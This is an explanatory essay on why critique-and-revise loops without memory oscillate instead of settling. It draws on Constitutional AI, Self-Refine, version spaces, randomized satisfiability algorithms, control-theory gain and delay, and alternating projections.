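# Why correction loops without memory oscillate instead of settling on what people want

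## What a correction loop is, and what it means for one to have no memory

A correction loop is a process that produces an output, gets a critique, revises the output and repeats. Language models run such loops on their own drafts, AI developers use them to make training data, and anyone who keeps asking an assistant to change a letter is running one by hand. Some loops settle on a version that the person accepts, while others oscillate, making a change and later undoing it.

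*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, contains a small example. The researchers asked a language model how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, then had it criticise and rewrite its own answer four times. The first rewrite replaced tips for shoplifters with advice against theft. In its third critique, the model wrote that the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which it already did, and should discourage the crime more strongly. The third rewrite opened by saying that theft is illegal and closed with a plea not to commit a crime. In its fourth critique, the model wrote that such frank talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, and the fourth rewrite didn't mention the law. The run ended there, but if a fifth critique had resembled the third, the next rewrite would presumably have mentioned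 the law again.

### The loop as a rule

Write $x$ for the task, $y_t$ for the output after $t$ rounds, $c_t$ for the critique of that output, and $h_t$ for the history, meaning whatever earlier outputs and critiques the loop has kept. Each round then follows one rule:

$$y_{t+1} = \text{reviser}(x,\; y_t,\; c_t,\; h_t)$$

The critic is whatever supplies the critique $c_t$, and can be the same model, another model, a program or a person. The reviser is whatever changes the output in response. A loop is memoryless when $h_t$ is empty, so each round uses only the task, the current output and the current critique.

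Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, use nearly the same equation in their tests of 19 models. They keep the history as a separate term so that they can delete it without changing the draft or the feedback. Their reviser also draws its next text from a probability distribution, which is closer to how language models work, because the same draft and critique can lead to different revisions on different runs.

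Many descriptions of the loop leave out history. In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey by Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), the critic is a function of the input and the output, and the reviser is a function of those two plus the critic's feedback. Neither uses a record of earlier rounds. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a similar loop of critique and revision, but also covers a variant in which the next revision depends on stored memory as well as the current draft.

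The simplest correction loop has neither memory nor a separate critique. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times, following the rule $V_{t+1} = R(V_t)$. In every round, the model received the same instruction, the paper's title and the current text. Nearly all of the abstracts stopped changing within the ten rounds, so a loop can settle without memory.

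### Three places where memory can be missing

The loop that later papers treat as the standard case is Self-Refine, from 2023. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model, $M$, for every job and gave it no extra training. Only the prompt changes from step to step. First the model writes a draft from the task and a generation prompt:

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}},\; x)$$

Then it criticises the draft:

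$$c_t = M(p_{\text{fb}},\; x,\; y_t)$$

The loop stops if it has used up its rounds or if the critique contains a signal to stop. Otherwise the model revises, with the whole record so far pasted into its prompt:

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}},\; x,\; y_0,\; c_0,\; \dots,\; y_t,\; c_t)$$

In the last two equations, the revision prompt contains every earlier draft and critique, but the critique prompt contains only the task and the current draft. The revision call therefore has the information needed to detect that it is about to restore a phrase removed two rounds earlier, but the critique call cannot detect that its new feedback contradicts its earlier feedback. *ATLAS* (2026), which still uses Self-Refine as a baseline three years later, describes the same arrangement, in which one model call critiques the current draft and another revises it using all prior drafts and feedback.

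The rule that picks the final output can also lack memory. Madaan and colleagues published a sample run of Self-Refine in which the model invents an acronym for a paper's title and scores each attempt out of 25 for qualities such as ease of spelling and relation to the title. The first attempt, CLoCK, scored 21. The next, CMNSC, which is nearly unpronounceable, scored 10, and then COMMIT scored 21. If the loop had stopped after one revision and returned its latest draft, the user would have got CMNSC instead of the much better CLoCK. Returning the best draft avoids this, but requires keeping the old drafts and their scores. Self-Refine ordinarily returns the last draft, but for acronyms, where a revision often improves one quality and spoils another, its developers used the scores to choose.

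Asking whether a loop has a memory therefore means asking three questions, one each about the critic, the reviser and the rule that picks the final output.

A critic's lack of memory does little harm if its standard stays fixed, but it becomes a problem when the standard can change between rounds. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the critic is a program that counts words and checks for required or forbidden ones. It looks only at the current draft, but it reports the same faults every time it checks the same draft.

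### A loop that draws a new standard each round

Constitutional AI changes the standard by design. Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to bait it into saying something harmful. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model generated the rest.

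For each prompt, the model writes an answer, and the procedure draws one of 16 written principles at random. Each principle consists of a request for a critique and a matching request for a revision. The model writes the critique, then the revision. The procedure attaches the revision to the original prompt as though it were the model's first answer, then repeats the process with a newly drawn principle, for four rounds in total. Each round starts with only the prompt and the latest revision, so the model critiques and revises without any record of earlier answers or critiques.

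Many of the 16 principles overlap, with slightly different wordings of a test for anything harmful, unethical or illegal. Others cover different concerns, such as whether the answer contains anything inappropriate for young children, or whether it sounds like something a sensitive friend or therapist might say. The principle about children probably explains the last turn in the shoplifting example, though the paper does not record which principle the model drew in each round.

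The developers then trained a fresh model on the revisions. The paper's overview describes using the final revisions, but its methods section describes using those from every step. To keep the new model useful, the developers also mixed in ordinary helpful answers, two for each of 135,296 harmless requests.

Bai and colleagues measured the effect of repeated revision by scoring the answers with preference models, which are trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Harmlessness scores rose with every further revision, and helpfulness scores fell. A combined score also rose. The researchers advise caution about these numbers, since such scores become less well calibrated at the high end. When they read the answers, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later ones was harder to see. The averages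 also cannot show whether individual answers swung back and forth. If half the answers gain a warning about the law in some round while the other half lose one, the mean hardly moves.

Oscillation did little harm here because the loop was making training data, so it didn't particularly need to settle. The number of principles made no clear difference to harmlessness scores, but the researchers expected more principles to produce more varied answers, which were useful in the next stage of training. A loop does need to settle when someone is using it to write a single finished letter.

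Practice has changed in two ways since both papers were published. First, *CoBG* (2026), a study of loops that write and revise board game rulebooks, notes that self-refinement often fails without an outside signal, and that many later loops therefore use tools or separately trained verifiers to do the checking. Second, making training data through critique and revision has become a family of methods. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) warns that weak critiques in such loops may reinforce superficial patterns without improving behaviour.

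The loops described so far keep their records in different places:

| Loop | What the critic receives | What the reviser receives | Which output counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | Task and current draft | Task, all drafts and all critiques so far | The last draft; for acronyms, a choice by score |
| Bai and colleagues | Prompt, current answer and a random principle | The same, plus the current critique | Revisions become training data |
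| Wu and colleagues | No separate critic | Title, current text and a fixed instruction | The version after ten rounds |
| Jiang and colleagues | Task, current draft and fixed rules | Task, current draft, list of faults and, unless deleted, the history | The first draft that passes every rule |

### What the draft remembers

A loop with no history still has the draft from the previous round, which is a kind of memory. In the shoplifting example, the suggestion to try assistance programmes appeared in the first rewrite and stayed through the other three without any record of earlier rounds, because it was already in the draft and nobody objected to it.

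The draft does not record the reason for a correction. The third rewrite includes the statement that theft is illegal, but nothing in it shows that a critic had just asked for more emphasis on that point. In the next round, the critic treats the sentence like any other and may delete it. Deletions lose even more information because they leave no text behind. A reader of the fourth rewrite cannot tell whether somebody considered mentioning the law and decided against it or whether the idea never came up.

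*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) makes a related criticism of the standard loop, calling it "ephemeral" because the model loses whatever it could have learned from the critique once the context resets. The paper proposes storing the feedback in documents that the model can consult later. It mostly addresses carrying lessons from one task to the next, but a loop that discards its history loses them between rounds in the same way.

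How much the lack of memory matters depends on whether the corrections conflict. If a person asks for a shorter letter and then for a mention of the deadline, the requests affect different parts of the text, and the draft can reflect both. If one request is for a warmer opening and another is for a more formal one, the draft may be able to reflect only one of them, and nothing in it will show that the other was ever made.

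### Settling, cycling and drifting

A fixed point is an output that the loop leaves unchanged. In the loop of Wu and colleagues, this means $V_{t+1} = V_t$, with every character the same. A model may keep moving hyphens in a text that is otherwise finished, so they also define an approximate fixed point. They count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the next and divide by the length of the longer version. They treat the text as settled if the result stays below 2 per cent and the word count changes by less than 3 per cent for two consecutive rounds. But removing the word "not" from a 1,200-character abstract changes only about a third of one per cent of it, so a loop that kept inserting and removing that word would still count as settled.

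A cycle is two or more outputs that the loop keeps repeating in the same order. Jiang and colleagues, who allow eight revisions, count a cycle when a run ends with a block of two, three or four drafts that appears twice in a row, as in A, B, A, B. They count a fixed point when it ends with three identical drafts. Both labels describe only what happened within eight revisions, and a longer run might have left the cycle or fixed point. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a looser notion of a cycle. Models paraphrased a text 15 times in succession, and each new paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds before, though the wording did not have to match.

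A recurrence is any return to an output that the loop has already produced, whether the loop then stays there or moves on. The term is wider than "cycle", since the sequence A, B, A, C contains a recurrence but no cycle. The shoplifting example contains no recurrence, because its five answers are five different texts. Only a single feature, the mention of the law, came and went. Similarly, in the acronym run, the score of 21 came back but CLoCK did not. Much of what people would call going round in circles is probably the return of a feature or a score rather than a whole output, and a test for identical drafts will miss it.

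Drift is gradual movement away from a starting point through a series of small changes. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewrote offensive or otherwise inappropriate arguments for 11 rounds, and the share that a classifier accepted as appropriate rose by 24 percentage points. Each edit stayed close to the meaning of the text it changed, but together the edits shifted what the arguments said and made the writing less fluent. Every step would pass a check against the previous version, and only a comparison with the original would show the total change. In image editing, *ConserveEdit* (2026) found that drift built up when a variant of its system checked each edit against the current image, without a mask to confine the change, and stayed flat when the full system checked against the source.

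None of these terms implies that the output is good. An acceptable output is one that the person would take without asking for another change, and there may be several. A loop can settle on an unacceptable output. Many of the failed runs of Jiang and colleagues ended by repeating a draft that still broke the rules. A loop can also change an output that needed no change. In the second round of the shoplifting example, the model called the answer perfect in its critique but rewrote it anyway, adding a few words about the cost of groceries. One variant of Self-Refine in *ATLAS* requires more drafts however good the first is, because the critic must mark every draft as not yet acceptable until there are at least three.

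There are four possible explanations for the oscillation. A critic or reviser with no record of earlier rounds may reopen choices already settled. The loop may over-correct, either by changing more than the critic asked for or by reacting to a fault that is already gone. The critic may be unreliable, finding fault with good outputs or changing its standard from one round to the next. Or several outputs may fit the person's wishes equally well, so the loop can move among them with no basis for preferring one.

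## The view that loops cycle because they forget

A loop without a history can restore a version that the critic rejected two rounds earlier, because it has no record of the rejection. On this view, forgetting is the main cause of oscillation, and a loop that kept its past critiques would settle. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* adds that each refinement takes several model calls, and a loop that discards the critique benefits from those calls only once.

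### Why a memoryless loop must settle or repeat

A short proof supports the view. Suppose that the critic and the reviser are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, and that the loop keeps no history. The task stays the same throughout, so the current output fixes the next one:

$$y_{t+1} = f(y_t)$$

If there are $N$ possible outputs, the first $N+1$ versions must include two identical ones. Call them $y_i$ and $y_j$, with $i < j$. Because $f$ always gives the same result for the same output, $y_{i+1}$ equals $y_{j+1}$, the versions after those are equal too, and the loop repeats the stretch from $y_i$ to $y_j$ forever. If the stretch is one step long, the loop has reached a fixed point, and if it is longer, the loop is in a cycle. If the cycle contains no acceptable output, the loop will never produce one after entering it.

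The proof doesn't show which of the two endings a loop will reach, and the abstracts in the experiment by Wu and colleagues mostly settled. It also gives no useful limit on how long reaching an ending will take. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write about $10^{4699}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens, so a loop could run for longer than anyone would wait without repeating itself.

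The proof also doesn't cover a reviser that works partly at random, as language models usually do. Such a reviser can leave a cycle. If the set of possible outputs is finite, the reviser always has some chance of eventually reaching an acceptable one, and the loop stops there, then it will reach one with probability 1, though this may take a very long time.

The proof also applies to loops with a little memory. A deterministic loop that keeps its last three drafts has only finitely many combinations of drafts to pass through, so it must eventually repeat itself. To guarantee that it won't cycle, the loop needs something stronger, such as a record of everything it has already ruled out.

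### An email that never gets finished

Suppose a person wants an email that is both formal and warm, and the reviser can change one of these features at a time. Of the four possible emails, the critic accepts the formal and warm one and has a different objection to each of the others: "neither", "warm but not formal" and "formal but not warm".

Now suppose the reviser responds to both "neither" and "warm but not formal" by toggling warmth, adding it if it is missing and removing it if it is there. If the email starts out neither warm nor formal, the first edit makes it warm. The critic objects that it is warm but not formal, so the reviser removes the warmth, and the email is back where it started. The loop alternates between these two versions forever, even though the warm version was one edit away from being acceptable.

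A reviser that picks the feature to toggle at random escapes the cycle. Write $E_2$ for the average number of edits still to come when both features are wrong, and $E_1$ for the average when one is wrong. When both are wrong, any edit corrects one of them. When one is wrong, half of the edits finish the email and the other half bring it back to "neither":

$$E_2 = 1 + E_1, \qquad E_1 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} E_2$$

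Solving these gives $E_1 = 3$ and $E_2 = 4$, so a loop without memory takes 4 edits on average to finish from "neither". The chance that it is still running halves every two edits and is below 1 in 1,000 after 20.

A reviser that never returns to a draft it has already produced reaches the formal and warm draft in exactly 2 edits. After the first edit it can't go back to "neither", and the formal and warm draft is the only other one within reach. Working systems sometimes keep a list of tried outputs for this purpose, but the rule can leave a reviser stuck when there are more features. With four features, a reviser that changes one at a time can arrive at a draft whose four neighbours it has already tried, so it must also be able to jump to a draft that differs in more than one feature.

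The example only partly supports the forgetting view. Keeping a record ends the cycle, but so would a better set of fixed replies. Each of the three objections can be assigned either of the two toggles, which gives eight possible sets of replies. Starting from "neither", four of these sets reach the acceptable email in two edits, and the other four cycle forever. The loop fails because it has a bad reply and no way to detect that the reply has already failed.

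Forgetting alone doesn't force a loop to cycle. A memoryless loop can always succeed on a finite set of outputs if it works through them in a fixed order, moving from each rejected output to the next. It needs no separate record, because the current draft marks its place in the list. This method is impractical for writing a letter, since it ignores the critic's comments and the list is far too long to work through.

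### Keeping every objection

A record of objections can be much more useful than a record of drafts. If the critic rejects an email for being warm but not formal, the objection applies to every email with that combination. An email with ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible versions, and this objection rules out 256 of them.

Mitchell (1977) built a learning method on this idea in *Version Spaces*. The program tracks all the rules that fit every example so far, a set that Mitchell called the version space. Each new example eliminates the rules that conflict with it. Mitchell discussed the method's use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for interpreting chemical spectra. Shopping systems that remember what a customer has criticised can narrow their products in the same way.

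For a correction loop, let $V_t$ be the set of candidates that remain after $t$ objections:

$$V_t = V_{t-1} \cap \{\, y : \text{objection } c_t \text{ does not apply to } y \,\}$$

The reviser takes its next draft from this set. Every objection applies at least to the draft that provoked it, so each round removes at least one candidate, and the loop must end. If at least one of the $|C|$ candidates is acceptable, the loop ends after at most $|C| - 1$ objections, which is three in the email example. This guarantee depends on the objections being sound, meaning that none applies to an acceptable output.

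Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method for writing programs automatically, works on the same principle. A learner proposes a program, and a verifier looks for a counterexample, such as an input on which the program does the wrong thing. The learner then proposes a program that fits all the counterexamples so far. Jha and Seshia note in *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) that the method always ends with a correct program if the set of candidates is finite. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), they explain that the loop ends as long as every reply contains a new example that rules out at least one candidate.

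The loop may still take a long time to end. Jha and Seshia relate its speed to the teaching dimension of the set of candidates $C$, which is the number of examples that a teacher who knows the answer would have to reveal, in the worst case, to single it out. No loop of this kind can guarantee to need fewer examples. For some sets the teaching dimension is $|C| - 1$, so even an ideal critic may have to eliminate the wrong candidates one by one.

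The same paper compares learners that store every example with learners that keep only their current program, the newest example and a fixed amount of other information. The second kind is close to a memoryless reviser. When there are infinitely many candidates, it can fail at tasks the first kind can do.

In the proof, a learner sees numbers from a hidden set and has to guess the set. The set is either one of a family of infinite sets of powers of 2, or a finite set that may contain powers of 2 but also contains at least one number that is three times a power of 2. If only powers of 2 arrive, the learner eventually has to settle on an infinite set, since that may be the answer. After that, seeing another power of 2, such as 64, doesn't change its guess, so the guess doesn't record whether 64 has appeared. If 96 then arrives, the set must be finite, and the learner needs to know exactly which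 numbers it has seen. A forgetful learner can't recover them, because it didn't keep the full list.

The forgetful learner can still solve the puzzle if the verifier has a memory. Jha and Seshia consider a verifier that returns only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct example so far. The learner can work out what it saw earlier by proposing carefully chosen sets and checking which ones get a counterexample. So a critic's memory can sometimes make up for a reviser's lack of one. But this verifier returns no counterexamples in tasks where every counterexample is larger than every correct example.

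Forgetting can also greatly increase the number of examples a learner needs when the set of candidates is finite. In *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, Raz (2016) studied a learner that must find a hidden string of $n$ zeros and ones. Each example gives a random selection of positions in the string and whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. A learner that stores slightly more than $n$ examples can usually solve them as a system of equations. Raz proved that any learner with less than $n^2/25$ bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with $n$. For a string of 1,000 digits, that much memory holds about 40 examples.

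The result shows that for some tasks, past feedback can't be compressed into a small summary. A current guess at the string takes only $n$ bits, far below the limit when $n$ is large. The result doesn't transfer directly to correction loops, because the examples arrive at random and not in reply to a draft.

### Version spaces applied to program correction

Tanaka and Sato (2026), in *Understanding Scattered Forest Search*, apply version spaces to language models that repair their own programs. Their baseline, Line, is a memoryless loop in which each critique is a repair instruction. They compare it with Iterative Refinement of Repair Instructions (IRRI), which generates several starting programs and keeps returning to them. As it does so, IRRI records which repair instructions have failed and uses those records to write better ones.

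A candidate in this analysis is a pair, made up of a program and a repair instruction to apply to it. The loop succeeds when it finds a pair that produces a correct program, and each failed test eliminates some pairs. Under IRRI, the set of remaining pairs never grows:

$$V_t \subseteq V_{t-1}$$

Under Line, the set shrinks only when the loop repairs a program it has seen before. Each new program brings new candidate repairs, so the set can grow again. Tanaka and Sato assume that the chance of meeting a known program in round $t$ is $1 - e^{-\tau t}$ for some small $\tau$, so early rounds mostly add candidate repairs.

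They also tested the methods with four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, allowing each method 16 programs per problem. IRRI did as well as or better than the earlier methods. Line's repair instructions resembled one another more closely from round to round, as expected of a loop that keeps no record of what it has already tried. In Scattered Forest Search, an existing method that mixes the two approaches, long chains of revision almost never produced the first correct program. On APPS, a set of programming problems, about 75 per cent of the solved problems had a correct starting program, and a single revision solved the rest.

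This is weaker evidence for the forgetting view than it may seem. IRRI's guarantee comes from its fixed starting programs, and the proof doesn't use IRRI's notes. A loop that kept returning to the same programs but deleted its notes would satisfy the same theorem. The experiments don't isolate the effect of memory either, because IRRI starts from five programs and Line from one.

The analysis also assumes that the objections are sound, even though they come from tests the models write themselves. Tanaka and Sato found that these tests wrongly rejected between 12.5 and 32.3 per cent of correct solutions, depending on the model and the set of problems. They consider the assumption reasonable in practice, since most tests don't reject correct programs. But a permanent record makes each mistake more harmful. Suppose the critic in the email example wrongly rejects the formal and warm version once.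 A reviser that never returns to a rejected draft would permanently lose the only acceptable email, whereas the random reviser would eventually come back to it.

### Memoryless loops that provably succeed

The main objection to the forgetting view is that some loops without any memory are certain to succeed quickly. The random reviser in the email example is a small case of an algorithm that Christos Papadimitriou analysed in 1991. *WalkSAT is Linear on Random 2-SAT* (Berenbrink, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues, 2024) describes variants of this algorithm as a mainstay of practical problem-solving software.

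Papadimitriou's algorithm solves a problem called 2-SAT. The task is to set $n$ yes-or-no features so that they meet every demand on a list. Each demand rules out one combination of values for two of the features. The algorithm starts from any setting. As long as some demand fails, it picks one of that demand's two features at random and flips it. It keeps no record of what it has tried.

*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives a short proof that this works. Pick any setting that meets all the demands, and let $d$ be the number of features on which the current setting differs from it. When a demand fails, at least one of its two features must differ, because the chosen setting meets the demand. A random flip therefore reduces $d$ with a probability of at least one half. In the worst case, $d$ moves up and down like a person taking steps left or right at random, with a wall at $n$ and the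 exit at 0. The average number of steps to the exit is

$$d(2n - d) \le n^2$$

With two features this gives 3 steps when one feature is wrong and 4 when both are, as in the email example. With 20 features, the loop needs at most 400 edits on average, although there are more than a million possible settings. Random problems are easier still. Berenbrink and colleagues proved that the average time on random 2-SAT grows only in proportion to $n$, up to the density of demands beyond which a solution is unlikely to exist.

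Demands can also involve more than two features, as long as each demand overlaps with few others. Moser and Tardos (2009), in *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma*, analysed a loop that starts from a random setting and looks for a demand that fails. It then redraws all of that demand's features at random, leaves everything else alone, and repeats. For each demand $A$, let $\Pr[A]$ be the chance that it fails in a random setting, and let $\Gamma(A)$ be the other demands that share a feature with it. The loop finishes quickly if one can assign every demand a number $x(A)$ between 0 and 1 such that

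$$\Pr[A] \le x(A) \prod_{B \in \Gamma(A)} (1 - x(B))$$

On average, the loop then redraws demand $A$ at most $x(A)/(1 - x(A))$ times. If each demand fails with a probability of at most $p$ and overlaps with at most $d$ others, the simpler condition $e\,p\,(d+1) \le 1$ is enough, where $e$ is about 2.718. For $m$ demands, the loop then makes at most $m/d$ redraws on average, as *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) derives from the general theorem.

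With 100 demands, each ruling out one of the 32 combinations of five features, $p = 1/32$. The condition then holds if no demand overlaps with more than 10 others, and the loop needs at most about 10 redraws. Intuitively, a redraw can only break the demand being fixed and its neighbours. Each of those 11 demands has roughly a 1 in 32 chance of failing, so a redraw causes about a third of a new failure on average, and the redraws eventually stop.

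Making this rigorous is harder. Moser and Tardos work backwards through a log of all the redraws, trace each one to earlier redraws that could have caused it, and show that long chains of causes are unlikely. The algorithm itself doesn't use the log.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The email example does not meet it, because each of the three demands has a 1 in 4 chance of failing and overlaps with the other two, so $e\,p\,(d+1)$ is about 2. Redrawing both features at random still finds the formal and warm email in four attempts on average.

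### Why entangled demands make forgetting costly

The random walk works less well when each objection names more features. *A Probabilistic Algorithm for k-SAT Based on Limited Local Search and Restart* (Schöning, 2002) analyses the walk for demands that name $k$ features each. Only one of the $k$ may be wrong, so a random flip may have only a 1 in $k$ chance of helping. With three features per demand, up to two thirds of the flips make things worse, so the walk tends to drift away from the solution.

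In the email example, suppose that the email must also be short, and that each objection lists all three features without indicating which one is wrong. If the email starts with none of these features, random toggling takes 10 edits on average instead of 4. With $n$ features and three named in each demand, random toggling can take on the order of $2^n$ edits.

Schöning's remedy was to give up after $3n$ flips and start again from a new random setting. This reduces the expected number of attempts to at most $1.5 \times (4/3)^n$, or about 470 for 20 features. Each restart discards even the current draft, so the remedy involves more forgetting. All these figures apply to this particular walk and don't limit how fast other methods can solve the same problems.

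A loop can instead record every demand and propose only drafts that meet all of them, so the critic never has to repeat one. If there are 100 demands, the critic objects at most 100 times, however many features each demand involves. Finding a draft that meets every recorded demand may take a lot of computing, but it doesn't take any more of the critic's time.

How much forgetting slows a loop therefore depends on how often meeting one demand breaks another. Suppose an email has ten features. If every objection names a single wrong feature, a loop needs at most ten edits, with or without memory. If every objection names all ten features and rules out only that exact draft, random toggling takes about 1,187 edits from the worst starting point. Keeping a list of tried drafts and going through the rest in random order still takes 512 on average. Memory helps most between these extremes, when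 the demands overlap but each objection still rules out many drafts at once. Raz's hidden string is an example. Each new piece of information typically involves about half of the digits and eliminates half of the remaining candidates, but a learner can use it only by storing it with the others.

Programming requests are often entangled, so a change made for one can easily break what an earlier one asked for. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 tasks and found that conflict between turns was the largest class of failure. A verification gate helped all the models consistently but recaps did not, so reminding a model of its earlier work may not be enough to make it preserve that work.

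## The view that loops cycle because they correct too much or too late

A loop that forgets nothing can still swing between versions if it corrects too much. Someone asks for a slightly warmer letter and gets a gushing one, then asks for a little less warmth and gets a cold one. Both revisions went in the right direction, but too far. Control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct themselves, deals with failures of this kind. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory's connection with AI to Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 identified feedback as the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems.

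### Target, error and gain

A feedback controller measures something, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference, or error. A thermostat does this with temperature, and a correction loop can do it with word count. If a letter has to have a certain number of words, the critic counts how many words the draft is over or under, and the reviser cuts or adds words. The gain, $k$, is the size of the change made divided by the size of the change asked for. If the critic asks for a cut of 40 words and the reviser cuts 20, the gain is 0.5.

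Write $e_t$ for the error after $t$ rounds. The critic asks for a change of $-e_t$ and the reviser makes a change of $-k e_t$, so

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t$$

Each round multiplies the error by $1-k$. For a draft that starts 40 words too long, five different gains give these errors, with minus signs for drafts that are too short:

| Gain | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
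| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 40 | −32 | 25.6 | −20.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 40 | −40 | 40 | −40 | 40 |
| 2.2 | 40 | −48 | 57.6 | −69.1 | 82.9 |

The error dies out if the gain is between 0 and 2. Above 1, the draft overshoots, ending up wrong in the other direction. At exactly 2, it alternates forever between 40 words too long and 40 too short. Above 2, the swings grow until they hit a limit, such as the draft's minimum length of zero words.

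This makes it fairly hard for over-correction alone to cause permanent swinging. A reviser asked to cut 40 words would have to cut at least 80, and keep making at least double the requested change in both directions. But a loop that eventually settles can still be too slow to be useful. With a gain of 1.8, the draft takes 17 rounds to come within a word of the target, compared with six at a gain of 0.5, and most people would give up well before the 17th round.

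Smaller corrections also help when the critic measures badly. If each word count is off by an independent random amount with standard deviation $s$, the draft's length eventually varies around the target with standard deviation $s\sqrt{k/(2-k)}$ for a gain of $k$. This is $s$ for full corrections, about $0.58s$ for half-corrections and $3s$ for a gain of 1.8. Correcting by less than the measured error, a form of damping, slows the approach to the target but reduces how much each miscount changes the draft.

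### Corrections that arrive late

Now suppose that each critique describes the previous draft instead of the current one. This could happen if a colleague sends comments on a version that the writer has already changed. The rule becomes

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-1}$$

With a gain of 1, which was perfect before, the loop now never settles. The reviser cuts 40 words and hits the target, but the next critique still describes the original draft, so the reviser cuts 40 more. Starting from 40 words over the target, the errors run 0, −40, −40, 0, 40, 40 and then repeat.

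To find out which gains are safe, look for solutions in which the error is multiplied by the same number $z$ every round. Substituting $e_t = z^t$ gives

$$z^2 - z + k = 0, \qquad z = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4k}}{2}$$

When $k$ is above $1/4$, the number under the square root is negative, so the solutions are complex and the error swings around zero as it changes size. The two solutions multiply to $k$, so each has size $\sqrt{k}$, and the size of the swing is multiplied by that factor every round. The swing dies out only if $k < 1$. Half-corrections, which approach the target smoothly when the critique is up to date, now overshoot it, with errors of 40, 20, 0, −10, −10, −5, 0, 2.5 and so on.

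Longer delays leave even less room. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gives the exact limit for a delay of $d$ rounds:

$$k < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4d+2}\right)$$

The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.618 with two and about 0.285 with five.

Itkin also tested the delayed rule with language models. Groups of model instances estimated numbers while a program that had the right answers used an earlier estimate to calculate a correction and suggest a new number. Itkin prompted the models to follow the suggestion and each other's estimates, and to use no outside knowledge. With a gain of 0.5 and no delay, the estimates overshot the truth in at most 4 per cent of runs for each of the six models tested. With a delay of five rounds, they overshot in 58 to 100 per cent. Because the experiment imposed the correction rule, it shows only that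 models can carry out a rule that makes estimates swing, not that ordinary critiques follow such a rule. In a separate test on 400 factual questions, where a model wrote the corrections in words, Itkin couldn't determine whether a five-round delay made the errors vary more or less, largely because the models often didn't answer.

In the standard self-refinement loop, the critic reads the current draft, so this kind of delay doesn't occur. Delays are more likely in systems with many parts. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) uses the term "control lag" for the number of steps between when a problem is detected and when the correction reaches the model. Showing the model every earlier critique could also create a delay, because it might respond again to a complaint it has already dealt with.

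Used properly, though, a history removes the harm. A reviser that knows which draft a late comment describes, and what it has changed since, can work out the current error:

$$e_t = e_{t-1} + (\text{change made since that draft})$$

If the comment asks for a cut of 40 words and the reviser has already cut 40, nothing remains to do. A memoryless reviser can't subtract its earlier cuts from the request, so lateness and forgetting cause the problem together.

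### Two demands that no draft can meet

Suppose a critic demands in turn that a letter have at most 100 words and at least 150 words. If the reviser corrects fully each time, the letter alternates between 100 and 150 words forever, even though no correction is larger than the critic asked for.

Half-corrections don't fix this. Let $L$ be the length after a cut and $H$ the length after an addition. In a steady cycle,

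$$L = \frac{H + 100}{2}, \qquad H = \frac{L + 150}{2}$$

which gives $L \approx 117$ and $H \approx 133$. For a general gain, the gap between the two lengths is $50k/(2-k)$, so a gain of 0.1 narrows it to under three words. The letter then hovers around 125 words and looks almost settled. But with full corrections every draft at least met one of the demands, whereas a letter of 125 words meets neither. Damping has hidden the conflict.

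If the critic reports both faults at once and the reviser averages the two requests, the letter stops swinging and settles at 125 words. That length minimizes the sum of the squared violations but still meets neither demand.

Damping can therefore help diagnose why a loop oscillates. If the loop over-corrects a single fault, a small enough gain lets it settle with no error. If the demands conflict, smaller corrections only narrow the swing, and the critic keeps objecting however small the corrections get.

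Mathematicians have studied this procedure for decades under the name of alternating projections. A projection moves a point to the nearest point that meets a demand, and the method projects onto each demand in turn. The theory mostly concerns convex demands, where if two points meet the demand, so does every point on the straight line between them. "At most 100 words" is convex because any length between two allowed lengths is also allowed.

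Fully correcting for each convex demand in turn converges, under mild conditions, to a point that meets all the demands if one exists and to a cycle if none does (Cominetti, Roshchina and Williamson, 2018, *A counterexample to De Pierro's conjecture*). With two demands that don't overlap, such as at most 100 words and at least 150, the cycle alternates between a closest pair of points, one meeting each demand, which here are 100 and 150 words. Censor and Zaknoon (2018), in *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems*, credit this result to Cheney and Goldstein in 1959, and the existence of cycles for any number of demands to Gubin, Polyak and Raik in 1967.

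A loop that converges can still go back and forth many times. If each demand is a straight line on a plane, each correction multiplies the distance to the crossing point by the cosine of the angle between the lines. At 60 degrees, six corrections reduce a distance of 40 to less than 1. At 10 degrees, the same reduction takes about 240 corrections, and the first few dozen would look much like a cycle. So a loop that keeps alternating between two complaints may be slowly approaching a draft that meets both demands.

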